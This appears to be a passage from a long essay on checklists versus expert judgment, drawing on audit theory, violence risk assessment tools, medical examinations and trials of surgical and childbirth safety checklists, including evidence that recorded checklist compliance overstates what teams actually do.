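A study for an aircraft manufacturer provides counterevidence, identifying pilots' departures from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. Dekker replies that departures may be just as common on flights that end safely, so counting them only before accidents proves little. He is right, but the same objection applies to Mann Gulch and Halifax, which he chose because they ended badly. Better evidence would come from observers who watch ordinary work and record how often people depart from procedures,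 how often they should have done so, and what happens next.

Such figures matter because people who may override a rule tend to find too many exceptions, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl warned about formulas. Suppose a rule is wrong in one case in 1,000, and a worker always recognizes that case but also sees an exception in 1% of the cases where the rule is right. She will make about ten needless departures from the rule for each justified one. That could still be worthwhile if a needless departure wastes ten minutes and following the rule when it is wrong kills someone. If both mistakes are equally dangerous, she should always follow the rule.

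The right balance therefore depends on how often the work produces surprises. In *Approaches to Safety*, Charles Vincent and René Amalberti distinguish "ultra-adaptive", high-reliability and "ultra-safe" work, each with its own way of managing risk. Mountaineers accept danger and depend heavily on personal skill, while airlines cancel flights in bad weather and standardize most of their other work. Dekker's argument is much more persuasive for mountaineers than for airlines. His best example of safe work with few written rules is the naval aircraft carrier, where crews learn mostly from one another.

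Departures from procedure can also become habits. Dekker describes how each shortcut that ends well can become the new normal, making the next one a small step. In *Does accepting that there is a gap between “work-as-imagined” vs “work-as-done” legitimize non-compliance?*, the Norwegian industry federation Norsk Industri suggests a practical compromise in which workers follow the rules and speak up if they can't. This suits a mechanic who lacks the right tool and helps managers learn which rules need rewriting, but it is of little use to someone escaping a fire.

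### Checking the system instead of the work

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor and former auditor, describes how auditing expanded from company accounts to hospitals, teaching and the environment. He traces this expansion to political demands for accountability and calls the result "rituals of verification".

His mechanism applies, for example, when a government wants proof that its universities teach well. Auditors cannot attend every lecture, and most could not tell a good physics lecture from a bad one, so they examine the university's own system for monitoring its teaching. To pass, the university needs records an auditor can examine, so it writes course objectives, collects student questionnaires and keeps minutes to show that a committee read them.

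Power thinks the audit then tends either to stay separate from the teaching or to change it. In the first case, a few administrators handle the documents while lecturers carry on as before. In the second, lecturers concentrate on whatever the questionnaires measure. *In checking, we trust*, a review in Times Higher Education, describes this danger as auditing imposing its own values on the activities it regulates. In both cases the public gets a reassuring report. If a scandal follows, people usually conclude that the audit was too weak and demand a stronger one, and the cycle starts again.

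Value-for-money audits promised to examine whether policies worked, but in practice they tended to look at costs and easily measured outputs, according to a summary of one researcher's work written for the REF, Britain's assessment of university research.

To test Power's theory, researchers could compare audit results with an independent measure of the work. If universities with excellent audit results taught no better than the rest, the audit would look like a ritual. Single cases are only suggestive, including that of Stafford Hospital in England, where patients received very poor care. In 2013, a public inquiry found that the hospital had preferred statistics and reports to evidence of patients' experience. But investigators looked closely at Stafford because it had failed, and other hospitals with similar paperwork may have been fine.

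Josephine Maltby begins her critique of Power, *There is no such thing as audit society*, by acknowledging that his idea has been extraordinarily successful. One reply to that idea is that even a superficial check can change behavior. Safe Work Australia, a government body, reports in a research summary that workplace inspections get managers' attention and encourage them to prevent harm. Examining a system can also be more sensible than examining the work. For example, an expert visitor might see five lectures out of several thousand, while a complaints procedure that students trust covers all of them.

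Power has moved some way toward this view. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), he still explains how keeping an audit trail disposes people to go on producing auditable records, but he adds that auditing does not always damage what an organization values and may enhance it. His argument was never purely a case against checklists, because auditors can use a great deal of judgment in assessing a control system and still learn almost nothing about the teaching. It is a good reason to look at the work directly, whether or not the auditor uses a checklist.

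### Answering for the form

A sign-off can mean different things to the person who gives it and the person who reads it. Dekker describes airline mechanics who service aircraft between flights, sometimes with half an hour to fix several problems and without the right tools or parts. Their supervisors take a sign-off to mean that the mechanics followed the procedures, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done despite these constraints. If something later goes wrong, investigators blame the violation of procedure and overlook the shortage of time and tools that led to it.

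The broader argument is that a checklist changes what a checker has to answer for. A house inspector who writes "I examined this house and it is safe to live in" has staked her reputation on the house being safe. One who ticks 80 items has vouched only for having checked them. If she misses a danger that is not on the list, she can point to the list in her defense, so she has less reason than the first inspector to look for it.

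The case of Dekker's mechanics shows that a sign-off is ambiguous, but not that it makes anyone less attentive. To test whether it does more directly, researchers could give two groups of inspectors the same list and the same houses, each with a planted defect that the list omits. One group would be held responsible only for completing the items, and the other for whether the house is safe. If the argument is right, the second group should find more of the planted defects. It might also raise more false alarms, because inspectors who fear blame for a miss have a reason to reject anything doubtful.

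The best reply is that lists can create responsibility as well as remove it. When five people in an operating room each assume that someone else has confirmed the patient's blood type, nobody is clearly responsible for the check until one of them has to sign for it. Relying on judgment also lets experts avoid blame, because it is hard to prove an expert wrong without a record of what she examined. The house inspector's form could also combine a checklist with judgment. After the 80 items, she would have to write in her own words whether the house is safe and why, and sign that too.

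## The case for structuring judgment without replacing it

The house inspector who completes her 80 items and then writes her own conclusion is using structured judgment, which fixes what a checker must examine and record but leaves the verdict to the checker. Its supporters hope the list will keep her from forgetting things while leaving her free to interpret the findings in an unusual house.

Meehl's successors think people collect information well but combine it badly, so they can object that structured judgment still leaves the combining to people. To answer them, its supporters need to show that a trained person who has worked through a list judges at least as accurately as a formula applied to the same list. Psychologists who assess the risk of violence have collected a good deal of evidence on this.

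### Rating the risk of violence

Staff at secure psychiatric hospitals have to advise on which patients with a history of violence can safely leave. They can rely on a clinician's unaided opinion, or on a statistical tool such as the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), which turns facts about the patient into a score and a probability of further violence. Psychologists dissatisfied with both methods developed a third, structured professional judgment, in the 1990s. Its best-known tool is the HCR-20, which covers 20 risk factors under historical, clinical and risk management headings.

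An evaluator using the current version follows seven steps. She first gathers the patient's records and, if possible, interviews him. She then rates the 20 factors. Ten concern his past, such as earlier violence, five concern his present state, such as symptoms of mental illness, and five concern his future circumstances, such as where he will live. *The Factor Structure and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist‐Short Version* gives the scoring as 0 if a factor is absent, 1 if it is possibly or partly present, and 2 if it is definitely present.

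The third step is to decide how much each factor matters for this patient. She then writes an explanation of why he has been violent, describes situations in which he might be violent again, and plans how to prevent them. She rates his risk as low, moderate or high only at the end. More factors generally mean more risk, but she doesn't have to give a particular rating for any given total.

Suppose two men each score 22 out of 40. One has been violent only when his psychosis was untreated, and he now accepts a monthly injection. The other scores lower on his history, but he plans to stop his medication and move in with a brother he has threatened. A formula that adds up the items gives both men the same rating, but an evaluator can rate the first as moderate risk and the second as high.

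### How the final judgment compares with a score

The fairest test compares the evaluator's final rating with the plain total of the same items. *The Association between Structured Professional Judgment Measure Total Scores and Summary Risk Ratings* (Chevalier, 2017) pooled 69 samples with 10,871 people. The chance of rating someone who later turned violent above someone who did not was 70.1% for the final rating and 69.8% for the total. The two differed significantly in only eight samples.

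The final judgment still added information. Among people with the same total, those with a higher final rating had roughly double the odds of violence. Evaluators apparently noticed things the total didn't capture, but lost about as much accuracy by weighing the items inconsistently. If so, a hospital would predict best by using both the total and the final rating.

Most comparisons of structured judgment with separate statistical tools also find no clear difference in performance. Guy (2008), in *Performance indicators of the structured professional judgment approach*, found that neither approach was clearly better in the 44 samples that allowed a direct comparison. Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues (2023), in *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, estimated discrimination at 69% for both the VRAG and the second version of the HCR-20. The HCR-20's ten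 historical items reached 72% when used alone, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that these items outperform the full list. Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies they reviewed as having a high risk of bias.

The main evidence on the other side concerns sexual offenders. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) reviewed 79 samples and measured accuracy by how far apart the scores of reoffenders and other offenders were. If the scores follow bell curves, discrimination for new sexual offenses was about 69% for statistical tools designed to predict them and 62% for both structured and unaided judgment. The gap was wider for violent offenses of any kind, at about 73% for the best statistical tools and 59% for structured judgment.

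These averages come from different studies of different offenders, and only five of the studies of sexual reoffending tested structured judgment. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon also found five studies, covering 375 offenders, that compared evaluators' final judgments with the sum of the same items. Judgment did slightly better overall, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The sum did better in two studies, both of which used students with little experience as evaluators. These direct comparisons are better evidence about the last step because they hold the items and the offenders constant. They suggest that a trained evaluator's final judgment doesn't reduce accuracy, but they don't show that it is better than adding up the items.

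Part of the dispute is about what researchers have tested. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* concludes that most studies support the HCR-20 as a statistical tool, with little evidence for it as a method of structured judgment. None of the 21 studies of the third version examined the steps in which evaluators imagine future violence and plan how to prevent it. Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025), in *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, found that tools beat unaided judgment across 31 studies and 45,673 judgments, but the advantage was in the tools' total scores. That result is good evidence for using a list but only indirect evidence for letting a person make the final judgment.

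The designers of these tools have an interest in the results too. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* describes an analysis in which studies by a tool's designers reported about twice the predictive validity that independent studies did, for both statistical tools and structured judgment. More important for patients, the overview also reports that, on average, only 41% of the people whom such tools classed as high risk went on to commit a violent offense.

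Supporters of structured judgment can reply that its tools should be tested on whether they prevent violence, not on how well they predict it. If a hospital rates a patient as high risk, supervises him closely and so prevents an assault, it has used the HCR-20 well, but in a study of prediction he counts as a false alarm. The right test would compare violence in hospitals that use the tool with violence in hospitals that do not. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* found only one study designed to show whether using it changed rates of violence. Supporters of statistical tools also have a practical argument, repeated in *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health* (2026), that a score is quick and consistent and gives a court a number instead of a word such as "moderate".

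### Scoring each aspect before the verdict

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019) take a similar approach to business decisions with a method they call the mediating assessments protocol. They designed it to counter three habits they see in job interviewers and company boards: forming an impression early and changing it slowly, making it more coherent than the facts allow, and giving some facts far too much weight.

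The protocol has three main rules. The decision makers choose a handful of aspects to assess before they look at the case. They score each aspect using only the evidence for that aspect. They discuss the overall decision only after they have scored every aspect, unless someone discovers a fact that settles it, such as fraud.

Suppose a company's board is considering whether to buy a competitor. The team investigating the deal writes a chapter on each aspect, such as the quality of the managers or the likely savings. Each chapter ends with a rating of how favorable or unfavorable its findings are to the deal, regardless of how important its subject is. Board members then consider each rating, first on their own and then as a group, and hold back general remarks about the deal. After the last chapter, they see all the ratings side by side, debate the deal as a whole, and vote. Kahneman said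 in an interview carried by the NZ Herald that the purpose of the protocol is "basically to delay intuition".

The evidence for delaying intuitive judgment until after traits are scored comes mainly from hiring. In 1956, Kahneman found that Israeli army interviewers' overall impressions of recruits predicted later performance poorly. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality and sociability, and the simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than the old impressions had. The intuitive ratings that interviewers gave after scoring the traits were also useful, and combining them with the average gave the best predictions.

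This agrees with Chevalier's result but does not quite support the protocol. In the army, the best prediction came from combining the average rating with the final intuition, whereas a board that votes after seeing the ratings can ignore their average. Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony advise against fixed weights, partly because executives reject methods that make decisions mechanical. That is a sensible reason for a consultant, since a formula helps only if people use it, but it does not make the vote more accurate.

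Their other reason, that aspects can interact in ways fixed weights miss, is stronger. Weak managers, for example, matter much less if the buyer plans to replace them. But anyone who dislikes the ratings can find an interaction to justify ignoring them, much as experts find too many "broken-leg" exceptions to a formula. A board could limit this by calculating a simple average of the ratings and requiring members to explain in writing any vote that goes against it.

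There is little direct evidence for the protocol. A venture capital firm that adopted it reported that it saved time and led to several distinctly better investments, but Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony acknowledge that measuring the effects will take years. One of the firm's techniques is easy to borrow. Its investors compare a founder with named founders they already know, rather than grading her A, B or C, so that everyone uses the same scale.

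### Checklists and global ratings in medical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklist items with overall judgments more directly than businesses have. In an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE, trainees move between stations and perform a task at each, such as stitching a wound or interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner can mark each action on a checklist as done or not done, or give a global rating of how well the trainee performed.

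Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in a test of 53 surgical residents at eight stations. Experts' global ratings were more consistent across stations than checklist scores, and corresponded better to the residents' level of training and to independent assessments of the finished operations. Global ratings from examiners who also had a checklist were no more reliable or valid than those given without one.

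That last result is a problem for structured judgment, because if working through a list improves an expert's verdict, the examiners with checklists should have given better ratings. The lists may have recorded the wrong thing for this purpose. A list of surgical steps shows whether the resident tied the knot, whereas Kahneman's interviewers scored broad qualities that bore directly on the verdict. The examiners may also have had little to forget, since they were watching a short task from start to finish. A psychiatrist with a thick file may need a list much more.

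In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) compared 14 medical students on clinical placements, 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family physicians. Each participant interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. The experienced physicians received the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

The likely reason is that experts skip steps they do not need. Suppose a checklist for headache has 20 questions. A student asks all 20 and scores 100%. An experienced doctor learns from her first question that the pain reached its worst within seconds. She suspects bleeding around the brain, asks seven more relevant questions and orders a scan. She scores 40% because she asked only eight of the 20 questions. A student who forgets 12 questions at random also scores 40%, so an examiner could not tell him from the doctor by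 their scores.

Checklists also lose information about quality, because a clumsy stitch and a perfect one can get the same tick. In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues (2002) went on to study videotaped interviews by students, residents and physicians, hoping to learn what experts do differently so that examiners could measure it.

The doctor's shortcut is only as reliable as her first impression. If she is wrong about the bleeding, the questions she skipped might have revealed the real cause, and an examiner who admires her confidence may not notice. Penalizing skipped steps is a flaw in a test of diagnostic skill, but it is less of a flaw in a test of whether a surgeon confirms the patient's identity, because no amount of expertise makes that step unnecessary.

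Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, gave checklists a better report. They reviewed 45 studies of 1,819 trainees who performed simulated procedures, mostly surgery, endoscopy and resuscitation. The checklists had 19 items on average. Many of the "global" scales were less global than the name suggests, with an average of six broad qualities, each scored on a scale of several points. The pooled reliabilities, where 1 is perfect, were:

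| Type of reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Examiners therefore agreed with one another about equally well using either method. Both figures may overstate agreement, because many studies deliberately mixed beginners with experienced trainees, who are easy to tell apart. Global ratings were more consistent between stations, but Ilgen and colleagues suspect this is partly because each station had its own checklist, while all stations used the same global scale.

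The figure of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks, because high agreement between items can result from the halo effect as well as from the items measuring the same underlying skill. An examiner who likes a trainee may score everything generously. The checklist figure of 0.66 comes from only four studies and is very uncertain.

The two methods usually ranked trainees similarly, with a correlation of 0.76. In 39 of the 45 studies, however, the same examiner completed both forms, so one score could have influenced the other. Both methods usually separated junior from senior trainees about equally well, and where they differed, the global rating typically did better. These results don't refute Hodges and colleagues, because nearly all the studies tested technical tasks rather than interviews. Experts can leave out half the questions in an interview, but they can't skip a surgical step such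 as closing the wound.

Neither method removes judgment. Ilgen and colleagues point out that the people who write a checklist use judgment to choose its items. They also think checklists may require less examiner training and give trainees more useful feedback, though both possibilities need more research. A comment such as "you did not check the airway" is more useful to a trainee than a score of three out of five.

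### Who may change the list

Structured judgment leaves the verdict to the checker, but someone still has to decide what she must examine. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) describe two models of workplace safety rules that differ on who should make that decision.

In the first model, rules are fixed limits on what workers may do. Managers and specialists write them in advance, try to cover every situation, and treat any departure as bad behavior to suppress. Only they may change the rules, so a weld inspector who thinks a checklist item is useless must complete it until they remove it.

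In the second model, rules are patterns that experienced workers develop and revise as conditions change. Competence is largely the ability to adapt a rule to the case at hand, as Dekker also argues. Inspectors may change the list themselves while on the job. This keeps the list suited to the work, but two inspectors may soon be using different lists, and dangerous shortcuts can spread as easily as useful ones.

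In a companion paper, Hale and Borys propose a compromise in which workers help write the rules and then discuss them regularly with their immediate supervisors. The supervisors bring in technical, safety and legal experts, who may know why an apparently pointless item exists. Workers can start a change to the rules but cannot make it alone. The proposal is reasonable, but it is not yet a finding, and Hale and Borys offered it as a framework for others to test.

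The two methods of structured judgment differ in whether users can change the list. A psychologist cannot remove a factor from the HCR-20, although she can decide that it matters little for her patient. Boards that use the mediating assessments protocol choose which aspects to assess, and companies that make similar decisions repeatedly can revise those aspects after reviewing how earlier decisions turned out. Keeping the HCR-20 fixed lets researchers pool results from many hospitals, while a company can fit its own list to its business but will have far fewer cases to learn from.

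### Where the three views disagree

The supporters of fixed procedure, trained judgment and structured judgment disagree on five points that evidence can help settle.

Supporters of the three approaches disagree about whether checking improves because of the list or the practice around it. Those who favor fixed procedure expect a good list to improve checking in most places that use it, while those who favor trained judgment expect the benefit to come from skill, teamwork and supervision, with or without a list. Supporters of structured judgment think a list helps only people who already know the job.

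Supporters of fixed procedure accept a completed record as fair evidence of a real check if its items are concrete. Supporters of trained judgment suspect it mostly shows that someone filled in a form. Those who favor structured judgment want the checker to record her reasons as well as tick the items.

Opinions differ on whether more detailed rules make inspectors more consistent and accurate. Some believe that precise rules leave less room for inconsistency, while others believe that too much detail distracts inspectors and that broad standards, such as Australia's for nursing homes, work better. Structured judgment calls for defining the items precisely but leaving inspectors free to reach their own verdict. The same disagreement applies to AI reviewers, which can score work against a rubric or give it one overall score.

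People disagree about whether checklists help catch hidden or unlisted faults. A checklist can send a checker to places she would have skipped, and its writers can add new faults as they learn of them. But it can also draw her attention away from what it omits. Supporters of structured judgment hope that she will keep looking beyond the list if she is accountable for the whole verdict.

Finally, the three sides disagree about whether a list stays useful once people or programs work to satisfy it. Supporters of fixed procedure would respond with better items and surprise audits. Supporters of trained judgment think any list becomes a poor guide once people know rewards depend on it. Supporters of structured judgment rely on an expert to reject bad work that meets every item, although people can also learn what impresses the expert.

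## Do surgical checklists make operations safer, and do teams carry them out?

Surgery is a good test of whether a checklist improves checking in every setting, because thousands of operating rooms around the world use much the same one. The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through the list's 19 items aloud during three pauses.

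At the sign-in, before anesthesia, a nurse and an anesthesia professional confirm, among other things, that the patient has verified his identity and the operation, that someone has marked the place to cut, that the pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood) is working, and that the team knows of any allergy. At the time-out, just before the first incision, everyone in the room gives their name and role, the team confirms the patient and the procedure again, and the surgeon describes the critical steps and expected blood loss. Someone also confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms the counts of needles, sponges and instruments, and the team discusses his recovery.

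One person can confirm some of these items at a glance, such as whether the oximeter works. Others require a conversation, which the team may do poorly or skip.

### The eight-hospital study

The first major test covered eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London, Manila and rural Tanzania. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the list and 3,955 afterward. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Gawande, one of the researchers, had helped develop the list. The death rates are based on fewer than 60 deaths before the change and about 30 after it.

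As in the Michigan catheter project, the hospitals received much more than a checklist. The researchers told each hospital where its baseline results were weak, and a local leader trained the staff with lectures, written materials or direct guidance. Three hospitals also had to change where patients received antibiotics, because doses given on the wards were often late. Across all eight hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics on time rose from 56% to 83%. Haynes and colleagues cite earlier research in which timely antibiotics alone cut wound infections by 33% to 88%.

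In the hospital that improved most, the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 30% to 96%. Wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, and all complications from 21.4% to 5.5%, as one would expect if the checklist got an effective drug to patients on time. Even without that hospital, the overall complication rate still fell from about 10% to 7%.

The drop in complications at another hospital, from 11.6% to 7.0%, is harder to explain. Staff there were already taking all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients, and that figure did not change. Better teamwork may be the reason, since the introductions and briefings were new and the researchers could not measure how well teams did them. The drop could also be due to chance or to the Hawthorne effect, people's tendency to work better when they know someone is studying them.

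Haynes and colleagues found that complications fell whether or not an observer was in the operating room. This only partly rules out the possibility that teams did better because they were being studied, since they knew about the study either way. The researchers also kept the study under a year so that a gradual trend could not explain much of the change.

The Hawthorne effect may be part of how a checklist works. *Pooled analysis of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist use and mortality*, which covers emergency abdominal surgery, suggests that going through the items together can create a "team-generated Hawthorne effect", in which colleagues watch one another. If staff improve because colleagues are watching, rather than researchers, the benefit should last after the researchers leave.

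### A randomized trial in Norway

A before-and-after study cannot rule out other changes that happened at the same time. Randomizing individual patients is also difficult, because a team that has used the list for one patient will still remember it when treating the next. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, avoided this problem with a stepped-wedge trial, in which every group eventually adopts the treatment but in random order. Five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals started using a 20-item version of the list one after another, three to four weeks apart. Operations before each specialty's start date served as controls.

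Complications fell from 19.9% of operations to 11.5%. If the checklist caused the whole drop, it prevented a complication in about one operation in 12. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance.

The main comparison left out 820 of the 3,083 operations that took place after the start dates, because the teams had used only part of the list or none of it. Leaving out such cases can make a useless list look effective. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have routine operations with a 1% risk of death, and 100 have emergency operations with a 10% risk. Nineteen of the 1,000 die, or 1.9%. The hospital then adopts a list that has no effect, and for the next 1,000 such patients, staff complete it in every routine operation but in only 20 of the emergencies. Of the 920 patients with a completed list, 11 die, or 1.2%, so the list seems to have cut the death rate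 by more than a third.

In Norway, the exclusions made little difference. When Haugen and colleagues counted every operation, the complication rate fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4.

Together, the two results imply a complication rate of about 15% in the excluded operations, which is higher than the rate with a complete list but well below the 19.9% in the control period. Partial use of the list, or the training that came with it, may have helped these patients. They may also have had different operations, since orthopedic surgery made up 33% of the control group and 55% of the group treated after the start dates. The effect remained after adjustment for specialty, urgency, date and several other factors, but random order does little to balance only five groups. The trial is good evidence that a checklist program can reduce complications in a wealthy country, but it doesn't settle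 the matter.

### Ontario and the size of the benefit

By the time the Norwegian results appeared, health ministries had already acted on the eight-hospital study. In July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this requirement as a natural experiment, comparing operations at 101 hospitals in the months before (109,341 operations) and after (106,370) they adopted a checklist.

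After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and many people took the study as proof that checklists do not work.

The figures don't support that conclusion. Urbach and colleagues estimated an odds ratio for death of 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. Death was rare enough that the odds ratio is nearly the same as a ratio of risks, so the data fit anything from 20% fewer deaths to 3% more. That range includes a modest benefit, but the near-halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study, a ratio of about 0.53, is far outside it.

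A modest benefit would be worth having. If the estimate of 0.91 is right and the checklist caused the whole difference, it prevented about 60 deaths in three months of surgery. By a standard calculation, though, a study would need more than 200,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10% fall from a death rate of 0.7%, and the Ontario study had about half that many.

The result for complications is less informative than the result for deaths, because it comes from administrative records, in which complications are much easier to miss. The records showed wound infections after about 0.6% of operations, compared with 6.2% in the eight hospitals before they adopted the checklist. Part of the gap exists because 61% of the Ontario patients went home the same day after fairly minor surgery. But Urbach and colleagues acknowledge that such records are worse than chart review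 and may have hidden a real change.

Six of the 101 hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce about five significant changes. Any of the six could have honestly reported its success, and a reader who saw only that report would think the checklist had worked.

The Ontario results also conflict with the eight-hospital study less than they seem to, because the study's clear fall in deaths came from its four poorer hospitals, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four high-income hospitals, which included Toronto General, the rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that chance could explain.

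### More to gain in poorer hospitals

De Jager, McKenna and colleagues (2016) found the same pattern in a later review of 25 studies of the WHO checklist, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*. Deaths fell significantly in three of the four studies from developing countries that measured them, but in none of the 13 from developed countries. Complications fell significantly in five of six studies from developing countries and five of 14 from developed ones.

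Counting significant results is crude, since a small study in a hospital where few patients die can miss even a large benefit. Another simple explanation for the pattern is that a reminder helps only people who would otherwise have forgotten. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues point out that hospital accreditors had long required surgical teams to mark the site and verify the patient's identity. Oximeters had been standard in North America for decades. By contrast, before adopting the checklist, staff at one of the poorer hospitals in the original study used an oximeter for only 69% of patients and never counted the sponges.

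In the only other randomized trial in the review, researchers at one Indian hospital assigned 700 patients having digestive surgery to an operation with or without the checklist. In the checklist group, 5.7% of patients died, compared with 10% in the other group. The overall complication rate did not differ significantly, which de Jager and colleagues regard as inconsistent with the lower death rate. This seems less odd given that the checklist group had significantly fewer serious complications, which are the most likely to cause death. However, the surgical teams knew which group each patient was in and may have treated the groups differently in other ways.

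*The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues, 2017) has the largest collection of data. It covers 44,814 patients in 27 countries, about 90% of whom had surgery with a checklist. After adjustment for age, illness and type of operation, the odds of death were about half as high with a checklist as without one, but the odds of a complication were the same. When Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues pooled these results with ten earlier studies, the odds of death were 25% lower with a checklist and the odds of a complication were 27% lower.

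Abbott and colleagues concede that hospitals where checklists are routine may give better care in general. Their data offer some support for this, since patients at those hospitals had just as many complications but died of them less often. The most likely cause is that nurses and doctors on the ward noticed complications sooner and treated them better, which has little to do with a checklist that ends when the patient leaves the operating room.

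On this evidence, surgical checklists probably prevent some complications, mainly where staff had been skipping effective steps. Their effect on deaths in wealthy hospitals is probably small and may be zero.

### When birth attendants took the steps and outcomes stayed the same

The BetterBirth trial, conducted in childbirth care, examined separately whether a checklist program changes what staff do and whether that change helps patients, which the surgical studies mix together. Katherine Semrau and colleagues published the trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2017. It covered 120 health facilities in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, half of which were randomly chosen to receive the WHO's Safe Childbirth Checklist and eight months of coaching visits.

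Observers watched a sample of births and recorded how many essential practices, such as washing hands, the attendants carried out. After two months, attendants carried out 73% of them in the coached facilities and 42% in the others. At 12 months, when the coaching had ended, the figures were 62% and 44%. But the program made no difference to the main outcome, the share of births in which the baby or mother died or the mother had a severe complication within a week. That share was 15.1% in the coached facilities and 15.3% in the others.

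The trial covered more than 150,000 births, so it would probably have detected a large benefit. Attendants ticking boxes without doing the work cannot explain the result either, because observers saw them do it. The steps that improved may not have been the ones that decide whether a baby lives. Giving an antibiotic on time protects a surgical patient whoever gives it, but a reminder to have a breathing mask ready does little for a newborn if the attendant is not skilled at using it or the hospital that takes emergency cases is hours away. The 73% rate may also have been too low, since the attendants left out about a quarter of the practices even while coaches were visiting.

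### What teams do at the three pauses

Nearly all of Ontario's 97 large community hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in 99% or 100% of operations in the first half of 2013, and the lowest figure was 91.6%. A coordinator in each hospital, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

Video recordings of operations give different results. Some hospitals use a system called the OR Black Box, which records audio, video and equipment data in the operating room. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*, used it to study 7,243 operations at seven academic medical centers in North America. Teams held a time-out in 98.4% of them, so a record showing only whether a time-out took place would be accurate. But teams went through only about a quarter of the time-out's prompts on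 average. The 43% of teams that introduced themselves went through 31% of the prompts, and the others 19%. Around three-quarters of the people in the room paused their work to take part.

Teams did worse at the final pause, the debriefing. They held it after 62% of operations, and on average just over half of the staff paused for it. By then the surgeon has finished the main task and people want to leave, even though this stage includes the sponge count.

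Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared video of 45 gynecological operations with the checklist records for the same operations. All took place in one Copenhagen operating room, where the hospital had expanded the list to 28 items and a nurse ticked them off on a computer screen. Teams completed 89% of the items according to the records, but only 47% according to the video.

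The gap varied a great deal from item to item:

| Item | Said aloud at the right time | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (time-out) | 100% | 100% |
| Known allergies | 82% | 89% |
| Needle, sponge and instrument count* | 42% | 100% |
| Whether the patient needs antibiotics | 11% | 69% |
| Team introductions | 7% | 96% |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 4% | 69% |

*As a share of the operations with a sign-out.

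The video figures understate how much checking the teams did. Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right pause. Staff counted the sponges and instruments and announced the result in every operation, but often more than ten minutes before they finished closing the wound, so many of these counts were not scored. Staff also tested the oximeter and the anesthesia machine without saying so. The patients were therefore safer than a score of 47% suggests, although a silent check does not prompt a colleague who knows something is wrong to speak up, and an early count can miss a sponge put in afterward.

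The records show a sign-out in 42 of the 45 operations, but the video shows one in only 36, so in at least six operations someone recorded a sign-out that never happened. The records also omit checks that teams did carry out, which makes them unreliable even when nobody means to deceive. At the sign-in, teams confirmed the patient's identity aloud every time, but the nurse ticked the item in only 87% of cases.

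The Copenhagen study is small, and all but one of the operations were planned. The staff also knew about the cameras, which had been in use for nearly a year, so unobserved teams probably do no better.

Observers in American operating rooms found even poorer use of the checklist. Singer, Molina, Li and colleagues (2016) report in *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist performance* that teams carried it out as intended in only 3% of cases. This standard is strict, since a team that does most of the list still fails if it omits one item. Teams completed more of the checklist when the surgeon supported it and the members communicated well. This fits Catchpole and Russ's doubts about whether a checklist can create teamwork, because the teams that used this one best already worked well together.

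Managers can raise recorded compliance through administrative measures alone. At the University Hospital of Split in Croatia, the director sent a letter making the checklist mandatory, and officials then met with department heads and audited the forms. Krstulović, Hrgović and colleagues (2025), in *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use*, found that the average form went from 78% to 95% complete. They examined only the forms, so they could not tell whether staff did more checks or only filled in more boxes.

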